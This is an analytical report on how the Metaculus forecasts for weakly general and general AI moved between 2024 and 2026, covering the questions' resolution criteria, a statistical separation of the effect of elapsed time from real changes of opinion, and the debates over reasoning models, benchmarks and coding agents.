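# Metaculus forecasts of the date of AGI, 2024 to 2026

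## What do the two Metaculus questions ask?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI about as capable as people across most tasks. Researchers have no agreed test for it, so any forecast of its arrival depends on what the forecaster counts as AGI. Two widely quoted forecasts come from Metaculus, a public website where thousands of people assign probabilities to future events and earn scores for accuracy. Question 3479 (the weak question) asks when a developer will publicly announce the first "weakly general" AI system. Question 5121 (the general question) asks the same about the first "general" system, which must pass harder tests that include robotics.

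The two questions ask when someone will announce a single AI system that can pass a particular list of four tests. This is narrower than AGI, although people often quote the answers as dates for AGI. The general question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*, was still open in early December 2026, when the median date from its roughly 1,900 forecasters was 15 April 2030. The meaning of that date depends on the four tests and on how Metaculus combines the forecasts.

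### From many forecasts to one date

On a date question, forecasters spread probability over a range of dates. Each forecaster builds a curve on a chart by combining up to five bell-shaped components and giving each a weight. If the range has an open end, they can place some of the probability beyond it. Metaculus then combines everyone's curves. The community median is the date by which the combined forecast gives a 50% chance that the event has happened, and the quartiles are the dates for 25% and 75%.

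The quartiles matter because the forecasts are lopsided. In late October 2025, for example, the general question had a median of June 2033, with quartiles of October 2028 and June 2045. The early quartile was less than five years before the median, and the late one was twelve years after it. A quarter of the probability fell after June 2045, which readers can't tell from a headline that gives only the median.

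Metaculus describes its Community Prediction as based on the median of user forecasts "weighted by recency", so a new forecast counts for more than an old one. This is meant to make the figure respond to large changes of opinion but barely move for a few extreme views. Metaculus illustrates the median with a yes-or-no question on which three people answer 80%, 60% and 20%. The median is 60%, while a plain average would be 53%. If the person at 60% withdraws, the median drops to 50%. The medians on the AGI questions can also move without anyone changing their mind, because recency weighting gives more influence to whoever has forecast lately.

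Metaculus excludes bots from the calculation by default, and forecasters don't bet money. Until November 2024 the site also ran a more elaborate aggregate that weighted forecasters by their past record. On questions that resolved in 2021, its Brier score (a measure of squared error, where lower is better) was 0.107, against 0.108 for the community figure. The small difference is a point in favor of the simpler method, but accuracy on resolved questions is weak evidence of skill at dating an event years away.

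### The weak question

Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested*, opened the weak question on 18 January 2020. The original text, Metaculus' *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), requires "a single unified software system" that can do four things, all of them easy for a typical college-educated person:

- reliably pass a Turing test, in which judges converse with a machine and a person and try to tell them apart, at the standard of the Loebner Silver Prize (a medal in a former chatbot contest);
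- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd sentences, such as Winogrande, where the reader must work out what a pronoun refers to ("the trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too big");
- match the 75th percentile of human students on the full mathematics section of an SAT, the American college entrance exam, from about 2015 to 2020, working only from images of the pages;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

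The 2020 text also required the system's training data to contain fewer than ten SAT exams. Metaculus has since dropped that limit, which hardly anyone outside an AI company could have checked.

"Unified" means that the system must be integrated enough to, for example, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or report its progress during the game. The rule is meant to exclude a bundle of specialized programs under one name. A public demonstration can settle the question, and so can a confident, credible statement from the developers that an existing system meets the criteria. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts whom the author chooses vote. Metaculus administrators then enter the result. The question resolves to the day on which someone first publicly described the system and its abilities, which could be earlier than the date of the ruling.

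Has AI passed? Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, argued in March 2026 that only the Atari game was left. In the post, which Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026) reported, Mollick credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd sentences and GPT-4 with the SAT. (All three are OpenAI language models.)

The two written tests are the easy part of that claim to support. Mollick overstated GPT-3's ability, since its developers reported a best score of about 78% on Winogrande in 2020, well short of 90%. But the error matters little, because models have improved so much since. They can also now solve problems far harder than school mathematics. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems.

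The Turing test is less settled. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argued that it was the hardest of the four requirements because it is the only one with an opponent. Metaculus administrators have read the requirement strictly. They noted that Loebner judges had given the chatbots Winograd sentences, and concluded that judges must be reasonably well informed and trying to catch the machine. For GPT-6 Astra, AGI Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. A pass is fairly likely, but a single good result with an older model doesn't establish that GPT-6 Astra would "reliably" pass before such judges.

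The remaining test is *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player collects keys, opens doors and dodges traps across a pyramid of rooms. The time limit is 100 hours of play, or 21.6 million frames at 60 frames a second. *TopoExplore* (2026) reports that Go-Explore, an algorithm designed for exploring games like this one, reached the last of the 24 rooms in 62% of runs. The successful runs took a median of 42 million frames, or about 194 hours, nearly double the limit. The paper's new method did no better, at 60% of runs and 43 million frames.

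Beating the first level would not be enough for an AI either, because a player can finish the level after visiting only 15 of the 24 rooms, according to *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026).

A general model might learn the game faster than these specialized programs. AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments that come without instructions, and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. It needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. But those environments are turn-based, while *Montezuma's Revenge* requires well-timed jumps.

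The dispute over whether the weak question should already have resolved is therefore mostly about the game and the word "unified". Those who would resolve it say that an agent that can explore an unfamiliar game, notice its mistakes and try something else has the ability the question's author had in mind, even if its reflexes are poor. Those who would not resolve it rely on the exact wording. In *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a market on the play-money betting site Manifold, one trader staked 500 on "no", citing the game and the unified-system rule.

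There is a better case for applying the criteria as written. Forecasters are scored on them, and waiving one after six years would be unfair to everyone who took it seriously. Mollick also counts three tests passed by three different models, although a current model could probably pass all three. However, the rule requiring a unified system is weaker than it looks. A company could train one language model on SAT problems, Winograd sentences and this particular game. The model would then handle all of them and talk about what it was doing, which would satisfy the rule without making the model general in any interesting sense.

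### The general question

The general question drops the comparison with a typical college-educated person. Its tests need only be ones that "at least some humans" can complete. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*, a betting market that mirrors the question, reproduces the full criteria. One unified system must be able to:

- pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, with text, images and audio, before judges who have instructions to ask difficult questions and unmask the machine;
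- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 car, or something equivalent, from ordinary written instructions and with suitable robot hardware;
- answer questions correctly across many fields in a test set by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, known as MMLU;
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming exercises, counting only its first answer to each.

One success is enough for the car, and also for the Turing test if Metaculus administrators judge the test well designed. The question resolves on a demonstration, a credible statement by the developers, or a majority vote of its author and two experts, whichever comes first.

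The MMLU requirement has become easier. The mirrored text requires 75% in every subject as well as 90% on average. By March 2026 only the average requirement remained, according to the copy of the question in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*. Under the old wording, an otherwise excellent system could have failed because one subject had faulty answer keys.

AI has almost certainly met the new version. Humanity's Last Exam, a later and much harder test, was created because leading models already scored above 90% on MMLU, and GPT-6 Astra scores 57.2% on that harder test with tools. Forecasters had expected something like this. The median forecast on a separate Metaculus question, *When will AI achieve competency on multi-choice questions* (2020), was at one point July 2025.

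An AI system could probably pass the programming test too, but the evidence is indirect. The results AGI Society lists for GPT-6 Astra are from newer benchmarks, such as 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, and nobody can convert them into an APPS score.

The other two tests are further from being passed, or at least have been tried less. Evidence from earlier GPT models in ordinary conversation does not show how a model would do in a two-hour test with judges who are trying to identify the machine. A model could also fail for a reason that has little to do with intelligence: a judge can ask about something public chatbots refuse to discuss, such as how to make a chemical weapon, and a stock refusal would reveal the machine. A developer would have to build a version that imitates a person convincingly, and it is not obvious why a company would do that.

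*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) gave several language models control of simulated and real robot bodies, including a robotic arm and a four-legged robot. Work of this kind tests whether a model's reasoning carries over to physical control. Building the car from a detailed kit and its instructions would take much longer and involve many more chances to drop a part.

The unified rule matters more here than in the weak question. OpenAI's proof on Navier–Stokes, a famous problem about fluids, came from an internal model stronger than GPT-6 Astra, and Astra then helped check the proof. AGI Society rightly concludes that the combined abilities of a company's models don't show what any one of them can do.

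Vague claims that AGI has arrived do not settle the question either. In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "I do think we're there", but he gave no definition or test. The question was still open three months later.

### Too strict or too loose?

Some critics find the general question too strict, and others find it too lenient. It may be too strict because it requires an AI to assemble a model car. An AI that could do all office work but failed this test would transform the economy without resolving the question. Manifold's *In what year will we have AGI* calls the Metaculus list a good start, but drops the robotics test and makes the other requirements stronger. The usual defense of the robotics test is that people work with their hands as well as their heads, so a machine "about as capable as people" should too. That is a fair reading of the term, but it means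 the median forecast may be later than the date when AI can do most desk work, which is the date many readers have in mind.

Others find the question too loose. Apart from the car, nothing on the list takes longer than two hours, while real jobs involve projects that run for weeks, with changing goals and colleagues to keep informed. A system could pass every test and still be unable to replace most workers. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* raises a related worry, that a model unable to develop new abilities might qualify. In April 2026 traders put the chance that it was too weak at 76%, but this is weak evidence because the market is tiny and its creator decides the outcome by personal judgment.

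One reply to this complaint is that the adversarial Turing test is broader than it sounds. A judge with two hours can teach the system an invented game or return to an earlier mistake, which would probably expose a rigid system, although two hours is still much shorter than a month. Another reply is that a forecasting question needs an outcome that readers can agree on. Metaculus gives "When will the United States collapse?" as an example of a question too ambiguous to use, and "When could AI replace most workers?" would be similarly ambiguous.

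Both complaints are sound, and they don't cancel out because they concern different abilities. If AI has already passed the exam and nearly passed the programming test, the date now depends mainly on robotics and on whether anyone runs a serious Turing test. But some forecasters may be predicting when AI will meet their own definition of AGI, and a score that arrives years from now gives them little incentive to read the question's detailed criteria.

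The medians had already fallen a long way before 2024. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the weak question's median went from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year, and that the general question's median also moved much closer after 2020. The weak question had not resolved by the end of January 2026.

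## How did the median dates move, and how much was the passing of time?

On 22 February 2025, the median for the general question was 4 April 2030. In early December 2026 it was 15 April 2030, eleven days later, though it had reached November 2033 in between. The median for the weak question moved later until at least June 2026, then moved earlier by more than nine months.

The passing of time alone can explain some of this movement. Someone who always thinks AGI is two years away will name a later date every month, and a forecaster who learns nothing new still has to rule out dates that have passed. The table therefore shows the remaining wait (the time from the day of the reading to the median date) beside each median.

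Most of the readings come from dated copies of Metaculus pages. The earliest for the general question is a February 2025 copy of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* (2020). The earliest for the weak question is a copy of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested*, which has two conflicting storage dates, 21 December 2024 and 28 January 2025. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, gives two more medians in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (2026), one for the start of 2025 and one for late January 2026. The newest copy of the general question lists an article from 10 November 2026, so it dates from that day or later. The wait until the median date is 3.4 years whether the reading is from then or from early December.

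| Date read | General question: median (quartiles) | Wait (years) | Weak question: median (quartiles) | Wait (years) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 | – | – | 11 Dec 2026 (10 Sep 2025 to 5 Oct 2029) | 1.9–2.0 | Metaculus |
| Start of 2025 | Jul 2031 | 6.5 | – | – | Wiblin |
| 22 Feb 2025 | 4 Apr 2030 (10 Oct 2026 to 18 Apr 2038) | 5.1 | – | – | Metaculus |
| 18 Jul 2025 | – | – | 2 May 2027 (28 Dec 2025 to 9 May 2030) | 1.8 | Metaculus |
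| 31 Aug 2025 | – | – | 19 Apr 2027 (9 Jan 2026 to 5 Jun 2030) | 1.6 | Metaculus |
| 30 Oct 2025 | Jun 2033 (13 Oct 2028 to Jun 2045) | 7.6 | 17 Oct 2027 | 2.0 | Anthony |
| 29 Jan 2026 | Nov 2033 | 7.8 | – | – | Wiblin |
| 15 Mar 2026 | Sep 2032 | 6.5 | – | – | Longterm Wiki |
| 20 Jun 2026 | Feb 2033 (20 Mar 2029 to Jun 2041) | 6.7 | 23 Jun 2028 (11 Nov 2026 to Mar 2032) | 2.0 | Metaculus |
| 26 Oct 2026 | 8 Nov 2030 (26 Mar 2028 to Oct 2036) | 4.0 | 3 Sep 2027 (23 Sep 2026 to 1 Nov 2029) | 0.9 | Metaculus |
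| Early Dec 2026 | 15 Apr 2030 | 3.4 | – | – | Metaculus |

### The remaining wait

On the weak question, the wait until the median date was about two years in the winter of 2024–25 and two years again on 20 June 2026. Over that time the median moved 560 days later, while 508 or 546 days went by, depending on which storage date is right. The median therefore slipped by slightly more than a day for each day that passed. The movement was uneven. The median moved 13 days earlier between mid-July and the end of August 2025, then moved later by six months over the next two months. By late October 2026 the wait was down to ten months.

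For the general question, by contrast, the wait rose from 5.1 years in February 2025 to 7.8 years in January 2026. If the forecast date had not changed, the wait would have fallen by almost a year. The wait has more than halved since January 2026.

Most of the general question's return to earlier dates came after 20 June, though well-known forecasters had been moving earlier before then. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026), which charts their revisions, found that everyone on the chart who updated between January and April 2026 moved earlier. In July, Wiblin (2026) said in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that the January episode might be "the worst-timed thing I've ever published", because the mood had turned just as the research for it was ending. The general question's median was February 2033 on 20 June, five months later than in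 mid-March. It moved 27 months earlier by 26 October, and another seven months earlier by early December.

The gap between the two medians widened from a little over three years in early 2025 to 5.7 years in October 2025, then narrowed to 3.2 years in October 2026. Forecasters' pessimism in 2025 was therefore probably more about what the general question adds to the weak question's tests, above all robotics, than about those tests themselves.

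Accounts of 2025 differ on how much later the median became, mostly because they start from different weeks. Wiblin described a "2.5-year extension", from July 2031 to November 2033, which is 28 months. Measured from February 2025, the median moved by about three and a half years. Both figures are right, but the February median was unusually early. The median had also been in 2031 in December 2024, then dropped by 15 months in the first eight weeks of 2025. Neither figure subtracts the time that passed between readings. Wiblin's two readings were about 13 months apart, so the expected wait for AGI grew by only 1.3 years.

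### What waiting alone would do

The remaining wait is a crude correction for the passing of time, because a forecaster who learns nothing new should not keep it constant either. As early dates pass without AGI, the forecaster must move their probability to later dates, and much of it goes to the long tail.

The size of this effect follows from the old forecast. Write F(t) for the probability that the forecast gave to AGI arriving by date t. If t passes and nothing has happened, the share of probability still in play is 1 − F(t), and the new median is the date by which half of that share is used up:

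F(new median) = F(t) + ½(1 − F(t)) = ½(1 + F(t)).

In February 2025, forecasters on the general question gave a 25% chance that AGI would arrive before 10 October 2026. That date passed without AGI. Ruling out the dates before it moves the median to the old 62.5th percentile, which is halfway in probability between the old median (April 2030) and the old upper quartile (April 2038). If it is also halfway in time, the new median is April 2034.

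A forecaster who agreed with the crowd in February 2025, and since then had learned only that AGI had not arrived, should by October 2026 have predicted AGI in roughly 2034. The actual median on 26 October was November 2030, about three and a half years earlier, and by early December the gap was about four years. The median's return to April 2030 therefore reflects more optimism than the same date did before.

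The same method splits the 2025 move into two parts. If the first 25% of probability was spread evenly between February 2025 and October 2026, about a tenth of the total probability had expired by the end of October 2025. Waiting alone would then have moved the median to about December 2031, but the actual median was June 2033. On this estimate, slightly more than half of the 38-month slip came from the passing of time, and the rest was a real shift towards later dates. This split is the least certain of these figures because the three published dates don't show how forecasters spread the first quarter of their probability. The later shift towards earlier dates was larger. Waiting alone would have moved the October 2025 forecast's median to about September 2035 by December 2026, more than five years later than the actual median.

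For the weak question, waiting could explain all of the drift in 2025. In the winter of 2024–25 the lower quartile was 10 September 2025. Once that date had passed, the same calculation gives a median of about May 2028. The actual median was April 2027 at the end of August and October 2027 at the end of October, so it slipped by less than waiting alone would predict. In June 2026 it was still earlier than the calculation, at June 2028 against an expected March 2029. Headlines that described the weak question's slide as growing doubt were wrong, or at least unsupported by these numbers. By late October 2026, waiting alone gave August 2029 but the forecasters' median was September 2027, a gap of almost two years, which is too large to attribute to an awkward choice of method.

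A date that slips every month can be consistent with careful forecasting. A careful forecaster expects a small move later if nothing happens and a very large move earlier if AGI is announced, so only the small moves appear in a period with no announcement. FutureSearch note that "Good Bayesians", people who revise their beliefs by the rules of probability, shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next update, but this applies to the average update across everything that might happen, including the arrival of AGI.

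### How far the straight line can be trusted

Straight-line interpolation assumes that forecasters spread their probability evenly between the median and the upper quartile, which they almost certainly did not. A lopsided forecast has more of that probability in the earlier years, which would make the 62.5th percentile earlier. Interpolating on the logarithm of the wait instead moves the general question's expected median in October 2026 from April 2034 to May 2033, and the weak question's expected median in September 2025 from May 2028 to January 2028. Neither change reverses any of the conclusions.

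The general question allows a check that doesn't assume a shape for the distribution. If waiting alone had moved the median, the December 2026 median of 15 April 2030 would be the 62.5th percentile of the February 2025 forecast. The 50th percentile of that forecast was 4 April 2030, so forecasters would have had to put an eighth of their probability on the eleven days between the two dates.

A more serious problem is that the calculation treats the crowd as one person. Suppose one forecaster is sure AGI will come within two years and another is sure it will take twenty. A single person who gave each view a 50% chance would abandon the first after three years without AGI. On Metaculus, the first forecaster picks a new date and counts as much as before, or more, because the new forecast is recent. A crowd's median should therefore move later by less than the formula implies. This may fully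 explain the weak question's results in 2025, since a group of people who kept saying "about two years" would produce them without becoming more optimistic.

Still, time passing without AGI can only move a median later, whether for one person or for a fixed group whose members keep the same weights. The general question's median moved earlier, from November 2033 to April 2030, so people must have changed their minds or there must have been a change in whose forecasts counted.

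### What happened to the quartiles

The middle half of the general forecast covered 11.5 years in February 2025 and almost 17 by October 2025. It then shrank to about 12 years by June 2026 and 8.6 by late October, the narrowest of the four ranges.

Between October 2025 and June 2026, the median moved only four months earlier, while the upper quartile moved four years earlier, from 2045 to 2041. The lower quartile moved five months later. Forecasters came to doubt very slow progress before they came to believe that AGI was close, a pattern the median alone doesn't show.

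The lower quartile was about a year and a half away in both February 2025 and late October 2026, while the upper quartile went from 13 years away to 10. So after accounting for the passing of time, the crowd's view of a very early arrival had barely changed, and most of the added optimism was about the later half of the forecast.

On the weak question, the upper quartile stayed about 4.8 years ahead through the summer of 2025, just as the median stayed about two years ahead. The upper quartile was 5.7 years away in June 2026 and 3.0 in October. The lower quartile in the October reading was 23 September 2026, a month before the reading was taken. Taken literally, this means forecasters gave a 25% chance that the event had already happened. Some may well have believed it had, given the dispute over whether a current model already qualifies. Others had probably not updated their old forecasts.

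### Old forecasts and new forecasters

A forecast that nobody updates keeps its probability on dates that have passed, so old forecasts keep the median too early. Metaculus automatically withdraws a forecast after 10% of a question's lifetime unless the forecaster confirms it or chooses another setting. On most questions that takes weeks or months. But the general question opened in August 2020 and closes in December 2199, so by default a forecast from the opening day could stand for almost 18 years, until 2038.

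In *Now You Can Reaffirm Your Predictions*, Metaculus asked people to confirm old forecasts that they still believed, because this should make the combined figure more accurate. It also told them that confirming had no effect on their own scores, so they had little incentive to do it.

Weighting by recency does more to limit the effect of old forecasts. Metaculus numbers the forecasts from oldest to newest and gives the nth a weight proportional to e^√n. Its rule of thumb is that about √N new or updated forecasts can substantially change the result on a question with N forecasters, which is about 44 forecasts for 1,900 forecasters. If all 1,900 forecasts still count, the newest 60 or so get half of the total weight and the newest 200 get about 90%.

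This makes old forecasts a poor explanation for the return to April 2030. If everyone had left their February 2025 forecasts alone, the median would have stayed at April 2030 throughout. Instead it moved to 2033 in the meantime, and by October 2026 the lower quartile had moved from 2026 to 2028, so people had clearly revised their forecasts. Old forecasts are a better explanation for how little the median moved in spring 2026. The general question gained only four comments between mid-March and 20 June, then 16 by late October and another 16 by early December. Comments are only a rough guide to how many people are forecasting, but the pattern fits the idea that the median barely moved partly because few people were looking at the question.

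The same weighting means that new forecasters can shift the median. Between February and October 2025, the number of forecasters on the general question rose from 1,499 to about 1,800. If those 300 newcomers had also been the last 300 to forecast, they would have held nearly all the weight, and the median could have moved to 2033 even if no one from February had changed their forecast. Earlier forecasters were updating too, and the published totals don't separate the two groups. From June to October 2026 the rounded total stayed at 1,900, so there were probably fewer than 100 newcomers, but the 100 most recent forecasts would carry about 70% of the weight.

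The best evidence that changes in who was forecasting don't fully explain the shifts in the Metaculus median comes from outside Metaculus. FutureSearch followed named individuals, and several of them, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in early 2026, the same directions as the Metaculus crowd.

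## Why did forecasters move later in 2025 and earlier in 2026?

There is little evidence on Metaculus of why its forecasters changed their forecasts. By early December 2026 the general question had 686 comments and about 1,900 forecasters, so at least 1,200 of them had never explained their forecasts there. Users also vote on "key factors", which are events and considerations listed on the site. In March 2026 the factor with the most votes on the general question, 84 in Longterm Wiki's copy, was a Chinese war with Taiwan, labeled "Earlier". A war would cut off much of the world's supply of advanced chips, so the label is almost certainly backwards. Reliable agents (AI systems that carry out many-step tasks with little direction) were labeled "later", which is no more plausible. On Anthony's weak question in October 2025, the factor with the second-most votes, 22, was a joke about an AI enrolling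 at an art school in Vienna.

In December 2026, the general question's list of factors included only one piece of news that can be dated, a post of 10 November in which the AI Futures Project moved its own forecast earlier. Metaculus shows it as something that "hastens" AGI. Nothing on the list explains why forecasts moved later in 2025, so the arguments below come from outside commentators. They show what well-informed people were debating, which is weaker evidence of why any particular Metaculus forecaster changed their forecast.

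### The arguments for later dates

The passing of time accounts for roughly half of how much later the forecast on the general question moved between February and October 2025. The remaining year and a half or so needs another explanation.

The optimism at the start of 2025 came from reasoning models, language models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3 that work through a problem at length before answering. Developers trained them by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to a right answer. This is easiest where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Many people hoped that skill gained there would spread to messier work, because training earlier models to follow instructions had made them more helpful on almost everything.

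This time, skill in mathematics and code carried over much less to other tasks. The new models were far better in both fields, but they still couldn't reliably book a flight or organize an event. In his 80,000 Hours essay on the change of mood, Wiblin cites a senior employee of an AI company who moved to later dates for this reason. A broad spread of skill had been one plausible route to very rapid progress, but it no longer seemed likely.

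Cost was another worry. Reasoning models do better partly because they reason better and partly because they spend longer on each question. Wiblin, drawing on the philosopher Toby Ord's analysis, attributes more than two-thirds of the gain to the extra time. If he is right, much of the recent gain was a one-off, because going from no thinking time to a minute was affordable, but the world doesn't have enough chips to give every ordinary question ten minutes or a hundred. On hard software tasks, some agents already cost about as much per hour as a human engineer.

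Companies could instead spend more on training, which they pay for once, but another thousandfold increase was not feasible. Reinforcement learning also gets little out of each unit of compute. The model has to generate its own material, most of it failed attempts. After what may be hundreds of pages of reasoning, it is told only whether it was right or wrong, not where the reasoning failed. Ord estimated that this might be one-millionth as efficient as the earlier stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word of human text.

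By February 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, had replied to both of Ord's points. It said that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year, and that the data behind the one-millionth figure are thin and come from early models such as o1 and o3. Wiblin notes that OpenAI spent $4,500 per question to pass a reasoning test called ARC-AGI-1 in late 2024, and $11 per question for the same performance a year later. Other researchers objected that efficiency was the wrong measure, because older models failed at almost every software task longer than about ten minutes, however long they worked on it, and reinforcement learning raised that limit.

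Epoch's reply about costs is the stronger of its two. At the rates Epoch gives, a capability that costs a hundred times too much becomes affordable in two or three years. High costs are therefore a reason to expect a delay in wide use, but a poor reason to move a forecast for the early 2030s by much. Wiblin also doubted the case for a slowdown, because AI companies have repeatedly found something new to scale up when an old method stopped producing gains.

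The complaint that models do poorly at ordinary work is harder to answer. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote that models were getting "more useful at the rate the long timelines people predict", however impressive they looked in demonstrations. Models soon plateau, unlike new employees, who improve over months on the job. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said on Patel's podcast on 17 October 2025 that there was "some over-prediction going on in the industry". FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Six Months Later* (2025) recounts that when Patel asked what would take a decade, Karpathy answered, "Actually making it work". The following spring, MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) cited findings that AI still failed at more than 95% of remote freelance projects.

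### What one careful forecaster changed

In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt reported how much the disappointment had changed a forecast of when AI research and development would be fully automated. Neither Metaculus question uses this test. At the start of 2025, Greenblatt gave full automation a 25% chance by the start of 2029 and 50% by the start of 2033. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, those figures fell to about 15% and 45%.

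The reasoning is based on time horizons, a measure by the AI evaluator METR. A model's time horizon is the length of the software tasks it can finish at a given success rate, measured by how long they take human experts. Greenblatt had thought horizons of eight hours at 50% success were plausible by then. Horizons were in fact doubling about every 135 days in 2025, faster than the 185 days of 2024 and the historical 210, but o3 alone might have caused the improvement. Greenblatt expected horizons to double about every 170 days from then on.

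At that pace, it would take another four years before AI could complete month-long tasks 80% of the time. For AI to reach that point by the start of 2028, the length of tasks it can complete would have to double every 96 days, and Greenblatt gave that about a 25% chance. Even then, automating research engineering would probably take more than another year, and automating the rest of AI research would take some months after that.

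Greenblatt lowered the estimated chance of a very early arrival by two-fifths but barely changed the figure for 2033. Steady progress on or slightly above trend was, if anything, a reason to expect fast progress to continue. This argument does not support the seven-year shift later in the general question's upper quartile during 2025.

It is doubtful that GPT-5 itself caused Metaculus forecasts to move later in 2025, because the weak question's median did not do so until September or October, after the release. However, disappointment with the model may have taken a while to affect forecasts.

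### Did AI fall short in 2025?

If AI had progressed more slowly than people expected, forecasts of benchmark scores and revenue from the start of 2025 should have been too high. Epoch AI checked this with a survey by AI Digest, which had recruited 421 forecasters, mainly through X and its own newsletter. Half of them expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, close to the general question's median at the time. The 421 forecasters predicted the best scores on five benchmarks at the end of the year and the combined annualized revenue of three AI companies.

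| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
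| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Only the SWE-bench forecast was too high. Some of the gains were smaller than the starting scores suggest, because o3 had already reached 71.7% on SWE-bench and 24% on FrontierMath. But the forecasts were about right on average, so these forecasters had little reason to move later based on the benchmarks.

The results also don't show who is right about AGI, because respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later. People can agree on next year's scores and still disagree by decades about AGI, because they disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch points out that RE-Bench problems are tidy and give quick feedback, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many tasks at once.

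The revenue forecast was the largest miss. Its starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date, and the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Even if forecasters had known that and expected revenue to triple, they would have predicted only $19.2 billion. Revenue actually grew 4.8-fold in a year. That growth is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI was of little use, but it doesn't refute Karpathy, because customers will pay for an assistant that answers questions and drafts code even if it can't do a whole job alone.

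Longer-run data also show no slowdown. Epoch's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, and the best model's score rose about twice as fast after April 2024 as before. Wiblin warns that there are few early data points, and that much of any speed-up probably comes from longer thinking time, which companies can't keep extending so quickly. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well several candidate curves predicted data the researchers had held back, and found strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models, on three of four measures.

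The events of 2025 gave forecasters fair reason to doubt the earliest dates, as Greenblatt did. To justify the larger move towards the 2040s, they had to believe that benchmark progress would keep failing to turn into useful work, and the revenue figures were already evidence against the strong version of that belief.

### Coding agents and mathematics

Over the winter holidays of 2025–26, Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, became popular with both programmers and non-programmers. A Google engineer said Claude Code took an hour to reproduce a prototype of a system that the engineer's team had spent a year exploring ways to build. In early February, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex came out on the same day, and each company said its model had helped build itself. According to Anthropic, the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with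 signs of coding agents more than doubled after late 2025.

This addressed part of the complaint about ordinary work, at least for programmers. It gave less reason to hope again that skills would carry over from one kind of task to another, because Anthropic had trained its models directly on such tasks. Wiblin also suggested that the technology might have become useful enough for large numbers of people to adopt it, without improving any faster than before.

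Time horizons did grow faster than Greenblatt had expected. METR estimated them at 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. That is a doubling about every 90 days, a pace Greenblatt had thought unlikely to last. But this rate is calculated from just two uncertain estimates, both at 50% success. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found Opus 4.6 only slightly above the recent trend at 50% success, and on it or slightly below at 80%. Todd saw a clearer jump with Anthropic's next major model, Mythos, whose estimated horizon at 80% success implied six months of progress in two months.

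Anthropic's own figures provide some evidence on whether AI could handle messy tasks. Tom's Hardware reported that Claude succeeded 76% of the time on the company's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic also measured eight times as much code per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026, but its paper *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

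None of this explains the timing of the Metaculus move very well. The general question's forecast first moved earlier between January and March, which fits the excitement over coding agents, but most of the return to earlier dates came after 20 June. AI's results in mathematics fit that period better. By September, GPT-6 Astra had solved nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest tier, while the best overall score at the end of 2025 had been 40.7%. Patel, who began in November to expect superintelligence by 2030, cited the speed of progress in mathematics as a major reason.

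AI's success in mathematics is evidence against the 2025 argument that training on checkable answers would soon stop producing improvements. It doesn't show that AI can manage messy work, because mathematics is the subject best suited to this kind of training.

### METR's report on Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) describes how it led many people to revise their forecasts. But ten days before the report came out, the general question's median was already November 2030, so the report can account for at most the last seven months of the move.

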